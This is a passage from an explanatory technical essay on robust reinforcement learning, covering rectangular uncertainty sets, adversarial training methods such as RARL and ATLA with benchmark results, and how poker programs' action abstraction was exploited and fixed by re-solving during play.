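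One likely cause is how much total change each set allows for a single dose. In the patient problem, the s-rectangular set limits the sum of the absolute changes across all three doses to about 4.2τ. If the policy always prescribes the same dose in a given state, the adversary can apply the full 4.2τ to that dose. The factor set limits the sum for any one dose to about 2.4τ.

A simpler explanation for the patient's large losses is that both sets let the adversary raise the probability of death in each period by up to τ, even where the nominal probability is zero. With the discount factor of 0.95 used here, the total discounted reward of a patient who never died would equal 20 periods of reward. An added 9 percent risk of death per period reduces this to about 7.4 periods, or 37 percent of the original total, which is close to the worst cases in the first row. With a KL ball, the adversary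 could not have added any risk of death in states where the nominal model had none.

### Which sets allow a step-by-step solution

Work from 2024 to 2026 shows how far one can go beyond rectangular sets. In *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2024) studies when a Bellman-type equation can solve a robust MDP. The paper finds that for every non-rectangular set compatible with this method, there is a rectangular set that gives the same results, both for evaluating a policy and for finding the best one.

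In the 2026 lecture notes, Grand-Clément proves that when U is convex and compact, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if U is s-rectangular. If U is not convex, the condition applies to the set together with all mixtures of its members.

The two waxed floors show why. Suppose a slip on the first floor delays the robot, but a slip on the second moves it toward its goal. The adversary would choose a slip probability of 0.2 on the first floor and 0 on the second. That pair is not on the diagonal, but the equation treats the floors separately and so allows it, which gives too low a value. If slips are harmful on both floors, the worst case is 0.2 on each. That pair is on the diagonal, so the equation gives the right value even though the set is not rectangular.

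Designers can sometimes use a non-rectangular set if they know something about the rewards. For example, problems with factor sets are easy to solve when rewards depend only on the current state and action. If rewards may also depend on the next state, Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor, and credits ChatGPT with finding the proof.

The proof can be illustrated with a guest list. At each step, the model draws a guest at random from a distribution that the adversary has fixed in advance. The reward is 0 if the guest knows the previous one, and 1 if the two are strangers or the same person. The adversary minimizes the average reward by spreading the probability evenly over the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. With k people in the group, the same person comes up twice in a row 1/k of the time, so the average reward is 1/k. Computing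 the worst case therefore gives the size of the largest such group, and finding that size is another classic NP-hard problem.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the Bellman operators that make step-by-step methods converge do not exist for non-rectangular sets. According to the more precise account in the lecture notes, the robust Bellman equation always has exactly one solution if U is compact, and repeating the calculation always leads to it. For a non-rectangular U, however, that solution can be the robust value over a larger, rectangular set, like the 0.11 for the ten corridors.

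Outside the rectangular case, the best policy may also need to remember the past, and it may depend on where the agent starts. Grand-Clément gives an example in which two states share one unknown probability. An agent that starts in the second state should always choose the first action there. If it has an equal chance of starting in either state, it should choose at random between the second state's two actions.

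### The case for solvable sets

Papers that assume rectangularity usually state the reason. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) introduces the assumption as a response to NP-hardness, not as a fact about how environments behave. The 2025 paper on non-rectangular sets does the same.

There is still a good argument for the rectangular set, because an error known to be on the safe side is easier to accept than one of unknown direction. If the rectangular set contains the realistic one, the calculated guarantee may be too low but never too high. A designer who keeps the realistic set but cannot solve the problem exactly has to search for the worst case. If the search misses it, as the first attack on the patched KataGo did, the guarantee is too high.

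A designer can also use the rectangular set to find a policy and then evaluate that policy on each of the real models. For the ten corridors, this takes ten ordinary calculations, and each gives 0.80, so the designer can report 0.80 instead of 0.11. But the evaluation doesn't change the policy. If the policy found in the first step sends the robot around the outside of the building, the evaluation gives 0.50. The designer would have to evaluate both routes to find the better one.

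How much the simplification loses depends on the problem. If all the uncertainty is in one state, treating the states separately with an s-rectangular set loses nothing. In the corridor example, the loss grows with each added corridor, because the larger set allows one more patch of ice.

The argument also depends on the rectangular set containing the realistic one. It fails if the designer shrinks the radius to get a better number, or uses a KL ball around a nominal model that assigns zero probability to an event that can happen. The guarantee may then be too high or too low. Designers can look for such mistakes by listing a few environments they consider realistic and checking whether the set contains them. An icy corridor would have failed this check under the 2.2 percent limit on slipping.

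## Which disturbances a simulated adversary can represent

In deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, there is often no written uncertainty set that a designer can check for a disturbance such as an icy corridor. Many robust methods instead train the agent against an adversary network, as Vinitsky and colleagues did, and the uncertainty set is everything this adversary could do within the designer's limits. To check whether the set contains a heavier arm or a blurred camera, the designer must work out whether the adversary could have produced the same effect.

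Some deep learning methods do state the set. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, let each next-state distribution vary within a KL ball of radius δ around the nominal distribution p̂. If V(s′) is the value of next state s′, the worst-case average over this ball is

the maximum over β ≥ 0 of [ −β ln( Σ p̂(s′) exp(−V(s′)/β) ) − βδ ].

The program only has to search for the best β, a single number. Next states with p̂(s′) = 0 drop out of the sum because a KL ball never covers them. However, the designer needs p̂, which Cui and colleagues estimate from recorded data with another neural network. With a simulated adversary, the designer only has to decide where the adversary may interfere and how strongly.

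### Forces on the body

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats simulator errors as extra forces on the robot. In its method, known as RARL, an adversary network applies limited force to chosen parts of the robot's body. Training alternates between this network and the one that controls the robot.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library of robust training methods, uses a version of RARL in which the adversary can push on the foot of the one-legged Hopper with up to 5 newtons. The implied uncertainty set contains every environment in which Hopper moves as it would in the simulator with some force of at most 5 newtons on its foot. The force can change at every step and depend on what the robot is doing. The set therefore covers disturbances that nobody listed, such as a sticky floor that holds the foot back with 3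 newtons.

Stronger gravity is harder to represent. If gravity increases by 20 percent, a 5-kilogram robot gains 5 × 9.8 × 0.2 = 9.8 newtons of weight, nearly twice the adversary's limit. Raising the limit to 10 newtons would not be enough, because gravity pulls on every part of the body and this adversary pushes only on the foot. The designer would have to let the adversary push on the other parts too, or let it change the simulator's gravity directly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) lists gravity and friction settings among the things a RARL adversary can change.

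Pinto and colleagues report that their agents coped better with changed test conditions and depended less on random initialization. Vinitsky's group later observed overfitting to a single adversary. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), RARL can also be unstable, even in simple linear problems, and has no explicit way to avoid rare disasters.

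### Added commands

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019), the adversary alters the commands that the agent sends to its motors, which requires no access to the inside of the simulator. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes some other methods in which the adversary occasionally takes over control.

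A robot with a single joint shows what such a set contains. Let w be the joint's speed, and choose units so that the command u, which lies between −1 and 1, is the rate at which the speed changes. The adversary adds d, which lies between −0.25 and 0.25, the limit that Vinitsky and colleagues used. The joint then follows

w′ = u + d.

A change to the joint is in the set if the adversary can always produce the same motion with a permitted d. For example, an arm k times as heavy accelerates 1/k times as fast, so w′ = u/k, and the adversary needs d = −(1 − 1/k)u to imitate it. At full command, this d is within the limit if k is at most 4/3. For lighter arms, k must be at least 0.8. The table shows how large d has to be for several changes.

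| Change to the joint | Added command that imitates it | Largest size needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arm a third heavier | −0.25u | 0.25 |
| Arm twice as heavy | −0.5u | 0.5 |
| Dry friction of 0.2 | Up to 0.2 against the motion | 0.2 |
| Friction of 0.1 times the speed, at speeds up to 5 | −0.1w | 0.5 |
| Command arrives one step late | Previous u minus current u | 2 |

The adversary can therefore imitate moderate changes in mass and friction, although neither was mentioned when the limit was set. This may help explain why Vinitsky's Hopper performed better with changed mass after training against several adversaries that disturbed only its commands. Friction that grows with speed is in the set only while the joint moves no faster than 2.5. Changes that are each within the limit can also exceed it when combined. For example, dry friction of 0.2 and an arm a third heavier together require a d of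 0.40.

An adversary that can change each command by at most 0.25 can represent a one-step delay only if the agent's commands change by no more than 0.25 per step. If the agent switches from full speed forward (1) to full speed backward (−1), the delayed command differs from the current one by 2. The designer could raise the limit to 2, but the adversary could then turn any command into any other, and every policy would have the same robust value. Building the delay into the simulator is a better way to cover it.

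*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that most methods with adversaries assume the designer has already chosen the uncertainty set well. It proposes a method for cases in which the adversary can select unrealistically hard conditions.

A blurred camera can affect the joint only through the agent, which may respond to the blurred image with a different command. The guarantee applies if this command never differs by more than 0.25 from the one the agent would give for a clear image. But if the agent trained only with clear images and disturbed commands, nothing in its training keeps the difference small, so the designer would have to measure it.

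When a robot has several joints, an adversary that adds to its commands also cannot imitate some physical changes. While Hopper is in the air, joint torques cannot change the path of its center of mass. Stronger gravity does, so no added command can reproduce its effect, however large the command is.

### Errors in what the agent observes

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) lets the adversary change only what the agent observes. For each true state s, the designer specifies a set B(s) of permitted observations. The adversary picks one, the agent acts on it, and the environment continues from s. In the most common version, each value in the observation may differ from its true value by at most a fixed amount ε.

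For the one-joint robot, ε = 0.05 covers random noise, a constant offset and slow drift in the angle sensor, as long as the total error stays within 0.05 radians. It also covers some delays. If the joint turns at 2 radians per second and a control step takes 8 milliseconds, an angle reading three steps old is off by 0.048 radians. A heavier arm is outside the set, because a false reading doesn't change how the arm responds to a command.

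When an agent uses a camera, its readings are the brightness values of the pixels. In a racing game, Chen and colleagues let the adversary change each value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The adversary can therefore make the whole picture 8 levels brighter. It usually can't reproduce blur, because blur turns pixels gray along a sharp edge between black and white, which changes them by up to about 127 levels.

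The 2020 paper gave no explicit algorithm for solving the whole problem, and it showed that an optimal policy that uses only the current observation does not always exist. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces ATLA, a method that alternates between training the agent and training the adversary. While the agent's policy stays fixed, the adversary can learn the most damaging false readings by ordinary reinforcement learning. One version of ATLA also gives the agent a memory of the last 100 steps, which can help it recognize a persistent error.

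An agent can be robust to an adversary that falsifies its observations and still perform poorly. For example, an agent that ignores its observations is unaffected by false ones, but it is useless for most tasks. Training has to balance high reward under normal conditions against low sensitivity to false readings.

### How robust methods perform outside their sets

Robust training often helps with disturbances that its adversary cannot produce. Chen and colleagues tested 17 robust methods and six standard ones, using 273 perturbation settings in total. Their largest comparison covered 14 of the robust methods and all six standard ones in 220 settings, most of which changed the simulator's physics. Tasks included walking, driving and opening a door. They scaled the scores so that 0 usually matches a random policy and 100 a strong reference policy.

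At the mildest of four levels of change, the robust methods scored 10.3 points more on average than the standard ones. The advantage fell to 5.1 points at the most severe level, where both groups scored lower. For the walking robots, the four levels changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. Domain randomization had varied the same quantities by up to 10 percent during training, so the mildest tests were at the edge of its range and the others were outside it.

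Part of the robust methods' advantage comes from the algorithms they were added to, some of which were already better than the average standard method. The next table compares robust methods with their own base algorithms. "Online" methods train by interacting with a simulator, and "offline" methods learn from a fixed set of recordings.

| Type of robust method | Average gain in points | 95 percent interval | Methods compared |
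|---|---|---|---|
| Online, aimed at observations or misleading cues | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 | 3 |
| Online, with forces or varied physics | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 | 2 |
| Offline, with a changed learning rule | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 | 1 |
| Offline, with altered data | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 | 1 |
| Offline, with a generative model | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 | 3 |

None of the three methods in the first row targets changes in physics, yet they gained 5.5 points in tests that mostly changed physics. This is good evidence that robust training can help against disturbances outside its intended set, though longer training may account for part of the gain. Two of the three methods were versions of ATLA and trained for about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it too.

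A separate set of tests on Hopper compared sources of disturbance. Among the online methods, domain randomization did best under changed physics, which it was designed for, and when commands arrived late. The version of ATLA with a memory did best with false observations, which it was designed for, and with altered actions. The best offline method varied by source. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's intended target does not reliably predict where it performs best. The online results fit a weaker version of this conclusion, since both winners did well on their intended targets and also on disturbances that their designs gave little reason to expect them to handle well.

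Combined disturbances caused much larger losses. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online method, ATLA with a memory, and the strongest offline method, which smooths the policy around the recorded states. On Hopper, they combined changes in mass, friction and motor strength with pushes, noisy commands and a delay of one or two steps. On Pusher, where a robot arm pushes an object to a goal, they combined changed physics with sensor noise and irregular timing. Both methods fell below half of their normal scores, and the combination lowered scores more than any single disturbance in it.

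The Pusher test was extreme because it varied the masses of the arm's parts from 0.03 to 32 times their normal values. The Hopper test is more informative because it varied masses and motor strength by less than 20 percent. Changes in physics reduced the Hopper's score the most, and delay alone reduced it by about two-thirds. A robot that balances on one leg may fall if its corrections arrive late.

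A policy can also score well while causing damage that the reward does not measure. In another test, a robot arm had to open a drawer without straining its joints too much. The arm opened the drawer in about 99.6 percent of trials with both domain randomization and a method that set an explicit safety limit. The strain stayed within the allowed range in 84 percent of trials with the safety-limit method and in none with domain randomization.

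### Small changes and natural changes

The size of a change to an image can be a poor guide to its effect. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations of two arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse, without robust training, so the test shows how an ordinary policy of this kind reacts. In a simulator, they measured how closely its movements still followed a recorded demonstration.

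At the strongest settings, the policy kept 95 percent of its normal performance under changed gravity but only 33 percent under image blur. The blur changed the image by only 13 percent, while a brightness change about seven times as large barely reduced performance. An uncertainty set that limits only the overall size of the change must include the blur if it includes the brightness change.

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) reports that agents trained against small observation changes were weaker than ordinary agents under some natural changes. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) concludes more broadly that certified adversarial training, which uses provable bounds on the effect of small changes, limits how well policies generalize.

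In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) tested agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup. Each agent controlled both cooks. Before each test game, Wang and Liu made at most three changes to the kitchen, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. The usual way of making soup still worked, but agents often failed when they saw an unfamiliar kitchen.

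One group of agents had trained with RADIAL, which protects against changes of up to 1/255 in each input. An onion on a counter typically changes an input from 0 to 1, which is 255 times this limit. Wang and Liu also trained agents on rearranged kitchens. Their own method, BAT, teaches an already trained agent to act in rearranged kitchens much as it did in the normal one, then continues with reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores over six kitchens.

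| Training | Normal kitchen | Random changes | Changes chosen to hurt the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

RADIAL agents scored lower than ordinary agents in every normal kitchen. When Wang and Liu chose the most damaging changes, RADIAL agents did better in five of the six kitchens and worse in the other. The exception is consistent with Korkmaz's finding. On average, though, training against tiny input changes gave some protection against misplaced onions. Training on rearranged kitchens gave far more protection, without RADIAL's large drop in normal performance.

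### Limits that depend on the sensor and the state

Using one ε for every reading ignores that some readings matter more than others. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) show this by adding a constant error of 0.4 to one of Hopper's readings at a time. The average reward was 3,548 without any error, 3,584 with the error in the torso's angle, and 415 with the error in the torso's speed of rotation.

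One proposed method uses sets in which each reading has its own error limit, which changes with the robot's state. A robot about to fall can tolerate less error than one standing firmly. The method also reverses the usual procedure, in that the designer first chooses β, the largest acceptable loss in discounted return, and the method then looks for the largest set whose worst case stays within that loss.

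Solving this problem exactly is usually too difficult, so they derive an approximate formula for the limit on reading i in state s:

rᵢ(s) = (κ − |gᵢ(s)|) / Mᵢ(s).

The term gᵢ(s) measures how quickly the expected quality of the agent's action changes when reading i changes slightly. Mᵢ(s) estimates how the effect grows with larger errors, and penalizes errors that change the agent's behavior a lot. The constant κ increases with β. Readings that strongly affect performance therefore get tighter limits, and a larger acceptable loss loosens the limits.

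Chen, Liu and Katz tested the method on three simulated robots, with policies from four training methods and four values of β. In 37 of the 48 combinations, the largest loss from any of their four attacks was at most β, and in 41 it was at most 25 percent above β. In the worst cases, the loss was much further above β, such as 128 where β was 40. Still, β was a better guide to the loss than a single ε. With ε = 0.10 on Half-Cheetah, the loss ranged from 1.4 to 253.5, depending on how the policy had been trained. These losses all come from particular attacks, so a stronger attack could cause larger ones.

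An attack can also cause a serious failure later in an episode while reducing the discounted return only slightly. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in these tests, a reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1 percent of its value. For one Hopper policy with β = 40, no attack reduced the discounted return by more than 31, but one attack reduced the total reward per episode from 3,203 to 1,198. Chen, Liu and Katz suggest using the average return instead, which would give later rewards more weight.

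So far, they have used these sets only to evaluate finished policies, and the effect of using them in training is unknown. The sets also bound each reading's error separately, so they include cases in which every sensor has its worst error at once.

The limits describe the sensor errors a policy can tolerate, which may differ from the errors its sensors make. Suppose the method gives a limit of 0.05 for error in the torso's measured speed of rotation. If measurements show that the sensor can be off by 0.1, the designer knows to improve the sensor or retrain the policy. Without those measurements, the designer cannot tell whether the real errors are inside the set.

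## Solving a simplified game: poker programs and bets they did not model

The rules of poker define every bet an opponent can make, whereas a robot's designer rarely knows all the errors a sensor can produce. For years, poker programs left most of the legal bets out of their models because nobody could solve the full game. Researchers can therefore measure how well such a program does against the bets in its model, then try to beat it with the bets left out.

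### A game too large to solve

Most of this research uses two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Before each hand, one player puts a small blind into the pot and the other puts in a big blind twice as large. Both get two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. On each turn a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. A raise can be any amount from a minimum up to all of the player's chips, which is an all-in bet. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins.

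Limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet, has about 10¹⁴ decision points. Researchers essentially solved it in 2015, using more than 900 processor-years of computation. The no-limit game played at the Annual Computer Poker Competition has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, according to Lisý and Bowling's *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016).

Developers therefore solved an abstraction, a smaller game that stands in for the real one. Card abstraction groups similar hands, and the program must play every hand in a group the same way. Action abstraction keeps only a few bets, such as a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that abstraction was long the best available method for large games of this type, and *Abstraction Agent* (2026) still groups cards. Brown and Sandholm point out in *Simultaneous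 Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* (2015) that it is hard to know which bets matter before solving the game, but nobody can solve the game without first leaving some out.

The solution is close to an equilibrium of the simplified game. Its guarantee covers opponents who use only the modeled bets and play all hands in a group the same way. Real opponents can bet any amount and see exactly which cards they hold, so they fall outside the uncertainty set in both respects.

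### Translating an unmodeled bet

When an opponent makes a bet that the model lacks, the program has to translate it into one that the model contains. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009), in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, call the usual method hard translation. It always picks the modeled bet whose ratio to the real one is closest to 1. If the two nearest modeled bets are p and a, the cutoff between them is √(p × a).

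Suppose each player starts with $1,000 and has put $10 into the pot, which now holds $20. The model contains only a pot bet of $20 and an all-in bet of $990. The program treats bets below √(20 × 990), or about $141, as the $20 bet and bets above it as the all-in bet. If the opponent bets $140, the program treats this as a bet of $20 and calls.

| After the call | Real game | Program's model |
|---|---|---|
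| Pot | $300 | $60 |
| Chips each player has left | $850 | $970 |
| Share of hands that must call an all-in bluff | 26% | 5.8% |

The last row shows how often the program has to call to make an all-in bluff unprofitable, assuming the bluff loses whenever the program calls. In the model, the opponent risks $970 to win $60, so the program can fold almost every hand without making the bluff profitable. In the real game, the opponent risks $850 to win $300. If the program calls with only 5.8 percent of its hands, the bluff earns an average of 0.942 × 300 − 0.058 × 850, or about $233. The opponent had already put $150 into the pot, so the average profit for the whole hand is about $83, whatever cards the opponent holds.

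The bluffer can bet less than the full $850, because with $300 in the pot, the program treats any bet above √(300 × 850), about $505, as all-in.

Schnizlein and colleagues built an attacker that never looks at its cards. It calls until three shared cards are on the table. If nobody bets then, it makes the largest bet that the opposing program will treat as a pot bet, and on the next round it makes the smallest bet that the program will treat as all-in. Against a program with hard translation, it won $27 per hand in a game with a $2 big blind. In the previous year's no-limit competition, the winner, which used hard translation, had beaten the runner-up by $0.22 per hand.

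They proposed soft translation, which chooses at random between the two nearest modeled bets and favors the closer one. If b is the real bet, the weights before scaling them to add up to 1 are

p/b − p/a for the smaller bet and b/a − p/a for the larger.

In the example, the program would treat a $40 bet as a pot bet 96 percent of the time. It would treat the $140 bet as a pot bet about half the time and as all-in the other half, and neither is accurate. Still, the attacker that ignores its cards lost $5.66 per hand against this version. Another attacker, which bet more with strong hands and less with weak ones, won $1.50 per hand instead of $5.42.

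Unmodeled bets had little effect on winnings when nobody chose them to exploit the translation. Two opponents that bet 75 or 125 percent of the pot, and otherwise played the equilibrium of their own simplified games, came within $0.07 per hand of breaking even against both methods. A developer who tested only against such opponents would have found nothing wrong. But Schnizlein and colleagues could work out within 100 hands how a program's hard translation divides up the bets, so an attacker doesn't need inside knowledge. Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* later showed that the earlier methods were highly exploitable and proposed another formula.

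### Local best response

Nobody could compute a perfect counter-strategy for the full no-limit game, so Lisý and Bowling developed local best response, an attacker that takes little computation. It needs access to the program's strategy. At the start of a hand, it gives equal probability to every pair of cards the program might hold. After each of the program's actions, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using how often the program would take that action with each pair.

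To choose its own action, it assumes that both players will only check or call after the program responds. Suppose the pot is $20 and the attacker considers betting $20. The program would fold half of its hands, and the attacker would beat 30 percent of the rest. The bet is then worth

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 20) = $9.

If the attacker would also have beaten half of the hands that fold, it would win 40 percent of the time by checking. Checking would then be worth $8, less than betting, so the attacker bets. It makes this comparison for every bet size on its list.

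As with the attackers in Go, its average winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability. The table gives those winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition, and Hyperborean was a 2014 entry. The "full-card" program used no card abstraction, but it could only fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in.

| Attacker's options | Hyperborean | Slumbot | Act1 | Full-card program |
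|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also pot bet and all-in | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Fold, call and 56 bet sizes | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

In the lower two rows, the attacker only checked or called in the first two rounds. The 56 bet sizes range from 5 percent of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus all-in. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 mbb per hand, because they give up the big blind half the time and the small blind the other half. The competition programs could lose at least four times as much, although no match among the top three in 2016 was decided by more than 24 mbb.

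The full-card program shows most clearly that a guarantee covers only the bets in the model. Lisý and Bowling computed a perfect counter-strategy restricted to the program's own four actions, and it won only 90 mbb. With 56 bet sizes, the low-compute attacker won 2,403 under hard translation and still won 1,981 under soft translation. An attacker with just the minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in won 1,849. This program played with 100 big blinds per player, half as many as in the competition, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the other columns.

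Unmodeled bets mattered less for the competition programs. Most of the attacker's winnings came from the pot bet and all-in, which the programs' models almost always included. Lisý and Bowling attribute these losses to card abstraction, since the attacker knows its exact hand and can calculate its real chance of winning. Removing card abstraction uses so much memory that the model can include very few bets, so a developer with limited memory had to accept weaknesses from either card abstraction or unmodeled bets.

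The method can also underestimate how much a program could lose. When limited to the full-card program's own four actions, the attacker lost 536 mbb, although a perfect attacker would have won 90. Letting the attacker use all 56 bet sizes from the first round cut its winnings against Hyperborean from 4,675 to 574, because it bet too much too early. A perfect attacker would never do worse with more options.

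### When a finer model gives a worse strategy

Adding more bets and finer card groups, an obvious remedy, can increase the program's exploitability in the real game. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, by Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), shows this in Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards and two betting rounds that is small enough to solve exactly. The table gives the first player's exploitability in thousandths of a chip per hand.

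| Bets in the program's model | Opponent limited to the same bets | Opponent allowed every bet |
|---|---|---|
| All-in | 238.0 | 5.7 |
| Pot, all-in | 373.3 | 2.8 |
| Half pot, pot, all-in | 185.4 | 2.8 |
| Half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | 94.0 | 0.4 |

In the middle column, adding the pot bet made the strategy much worse, but adding two more bets then made it much better. Similar reversals occurred with cards. A model that distinguished jacks, queens and kings gave a more exploitable strategy than one that merged jacks with queens.

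A smaller example from Waugh and colleagues shows why. The player chooses A or B, and at the same time the opponent chooses a, b, c or d. The table gives the player's winnings.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

The real game's minimax strategy plays B eight times out of nine and guarantees about 5.33. If the model gives the opponent only a and b, any strategy that plays B at least 62.5 percent of the time guarantees 7 in the model. These strategies include the real minimax strategy, and all of them guarantee at least 3.75 in the real game.

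Adding c to the model shifts the solver toward A, because c does well against B. The solver now plays B only about 55 percent of the time. The opponent's best answer to A is d, which the model still lacks. In the real game, d holds the new strategy to about 3.27, less than any solution of the smaller model guaranteed. The larger model is closer to the real game, but it gives a worse strategy because it accounts for a risk of playing B and omits the larger risk of playing A.

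Adding moves for the player to the model can also do harm. If the model contains only B and c, the player has to choose B, which guarantees 5 in the real game. If the designer adds A, the solver always plays it, because A earns 8 against c and the model leaves out d, the opponent's right reply to A. The real opponent plays d, and the player gets 0.

This can't happen if the model includes all of the opponent's options. Waugh and colleagues prove that refining the player's side then never makes the strategy more exploitable, and *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) gives a related theorem for abstractions of what a player observes. The right-hand column of the Leduc table follows this rule. In the same table, a player who can only go all-in is exploitable for 5.7 if the model includes every bet the opponent can make, but for 238 if it limits the opponent to all-in as well.

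These reversals seem to be less common in larger games. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues computed exact exploitability in limit hold'em and found that it fell steadily as the abstractions grew (*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, 2011). The theorem allows such reversals, but developers who enlarged their models were usually right to do so.

### Solving the model for too long

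In the same experiments, Johanson and colleagues used counterfactual regret minimization, a method in which two strategies play each other repeatedly and shift toward the actions that would have done better. The longer it runs, the closer the average strategy gets to an equilibrium of the abstract game. But exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose.

Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, report real exploitability for two abstractions of limit hold'em. In one, it fell to a low of 277 mbb after about 45 minutes and then rose to 305. In the other, it fell to 241 within an hour and then rose to 289.

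They call this overfitting, which is when a learning program keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. The small game from Waugh and colleagues shows how it can happen. Suppose the model contains A and B but only the opponent's move c, and the solver starts by playing A and B equally often. This mix earns 6.5 in the model and guarantees 3 in the real game. The more often the solver plays A, the more it earns in the model, up to 8, and the less it is guaranteed in the real game, down to 0. Stopping early would have kept some of the protection. In poker, the first steps also bring improvements that help against any opponent, such as folding bad hands, which would explain why real exploitability falls before it rises.

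Other findings fit this explanation. Johanson's group solved a version of the game that paid winners a 4 percent bonus. The resulting strategy was slightly less exploitable in the real game than the one computed with the correct payoffs, at 261 mbb instead of 267. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) reports that dropping some low-probability actions reduced the exploitability of a limit program. The precise probabilities in an abstract equilibrium are tuned to an opponent that exists only in the abstract game, so small changes to them need not make the strategy more exploitable in the real one.

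The 2012 paper also describes a remedy for limit hold'em. Its method keeps the program's abstraction but trains the program against an opponent that uses none, so the theorem from Waugh and colleagues applies. Storing such an opponent's whole strategy during ordinary training would take 140 terabytes. The researchers instead computed most of its best replies when needed and then discarded them, which reduced the storage for the opponent to about 1 gigabyte. In the same two abstractions, exploitability dropped to about 93 and 61 mbb.

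The less exploitable strategies lost by roughly 17 to 26 mbb against the ordinary solutions from the same abstractions, because they guard against moves that these opponents never make. A developer who mainly wants to win a tournament against other abstract programs could reasonably prefer the ordinary solutions. Limit hold'em also has only one bet size at each point, so the method did not have to handle the thousands of raises available to a no-limit opponent.

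### Solving again during play

A program can avoid translation by waiting until the opponent bets, then solving the rest of the hand with that exact bet in the model. After the $140 bet, it would solve a new game with $160 in the pot and $140 to call, so its record of the pot stays correct.

The program doesn't know the opponent's cards, and the right strategy depends on how likely each hand is. Treating those probabilities as fixed can make the program's strategy exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the opponent secretly writes down a move before the program chooses. If the program assumes that the opponent picked each move a third of the time, every reply breaks even on average, so a solver may return "always play rock". An opponent who knows this will write down paper every time. Ganzfried and Sandholm show in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*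 that re-solving in this way can produce highly exploitable strategies in some games.

The safeguard is to calculate how much the opponent could win with each possible hand against the program's old strategy, and to require that no hand could win more against the new one. In rock-paper-scissors, each written move averages zero against the old even mixture. Paper would win a full point against "always play rock", so the solver has to reject that strategy, and only the even mixture meets the requirement. If the solution is exact, the new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one.

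Two programs made the approach well known in 2017. DeepStack solves again before each of its decisions, looking ahead a limited number of moves and using a neural network to estimate what each hand is worth beyond that point. Libratus, which beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, started from a precomputed strategy for the whole game and solved the later rounds in more detail during play. When an opponent made an unmodeled bet in those rounds, it solved again with that bet included. In a simplified version of hold'em, Libratus's developers found that solving again left the strategy about a tenth as exploitable as translation did.

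DeepStack's developers tested it with local best response, which lost more than 350 mbb. This loss alone proves little, because local best response also lost to the full-card program when limited to that program's four actions. The comparison across programs is better evidence, because local best response with a long list of bet sizes won thousands of mbb from every program that relied on translation but found no profitable attack on DeepStack.

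Depth-limited solving, published in 2018, instead lets the opponent choose among several ways of playing out the rest of the hand when the look-ahead ends, so the program cannot assume one particular continuation. A program using this method on an ordinary four-core computer narrowly beat Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 competition.

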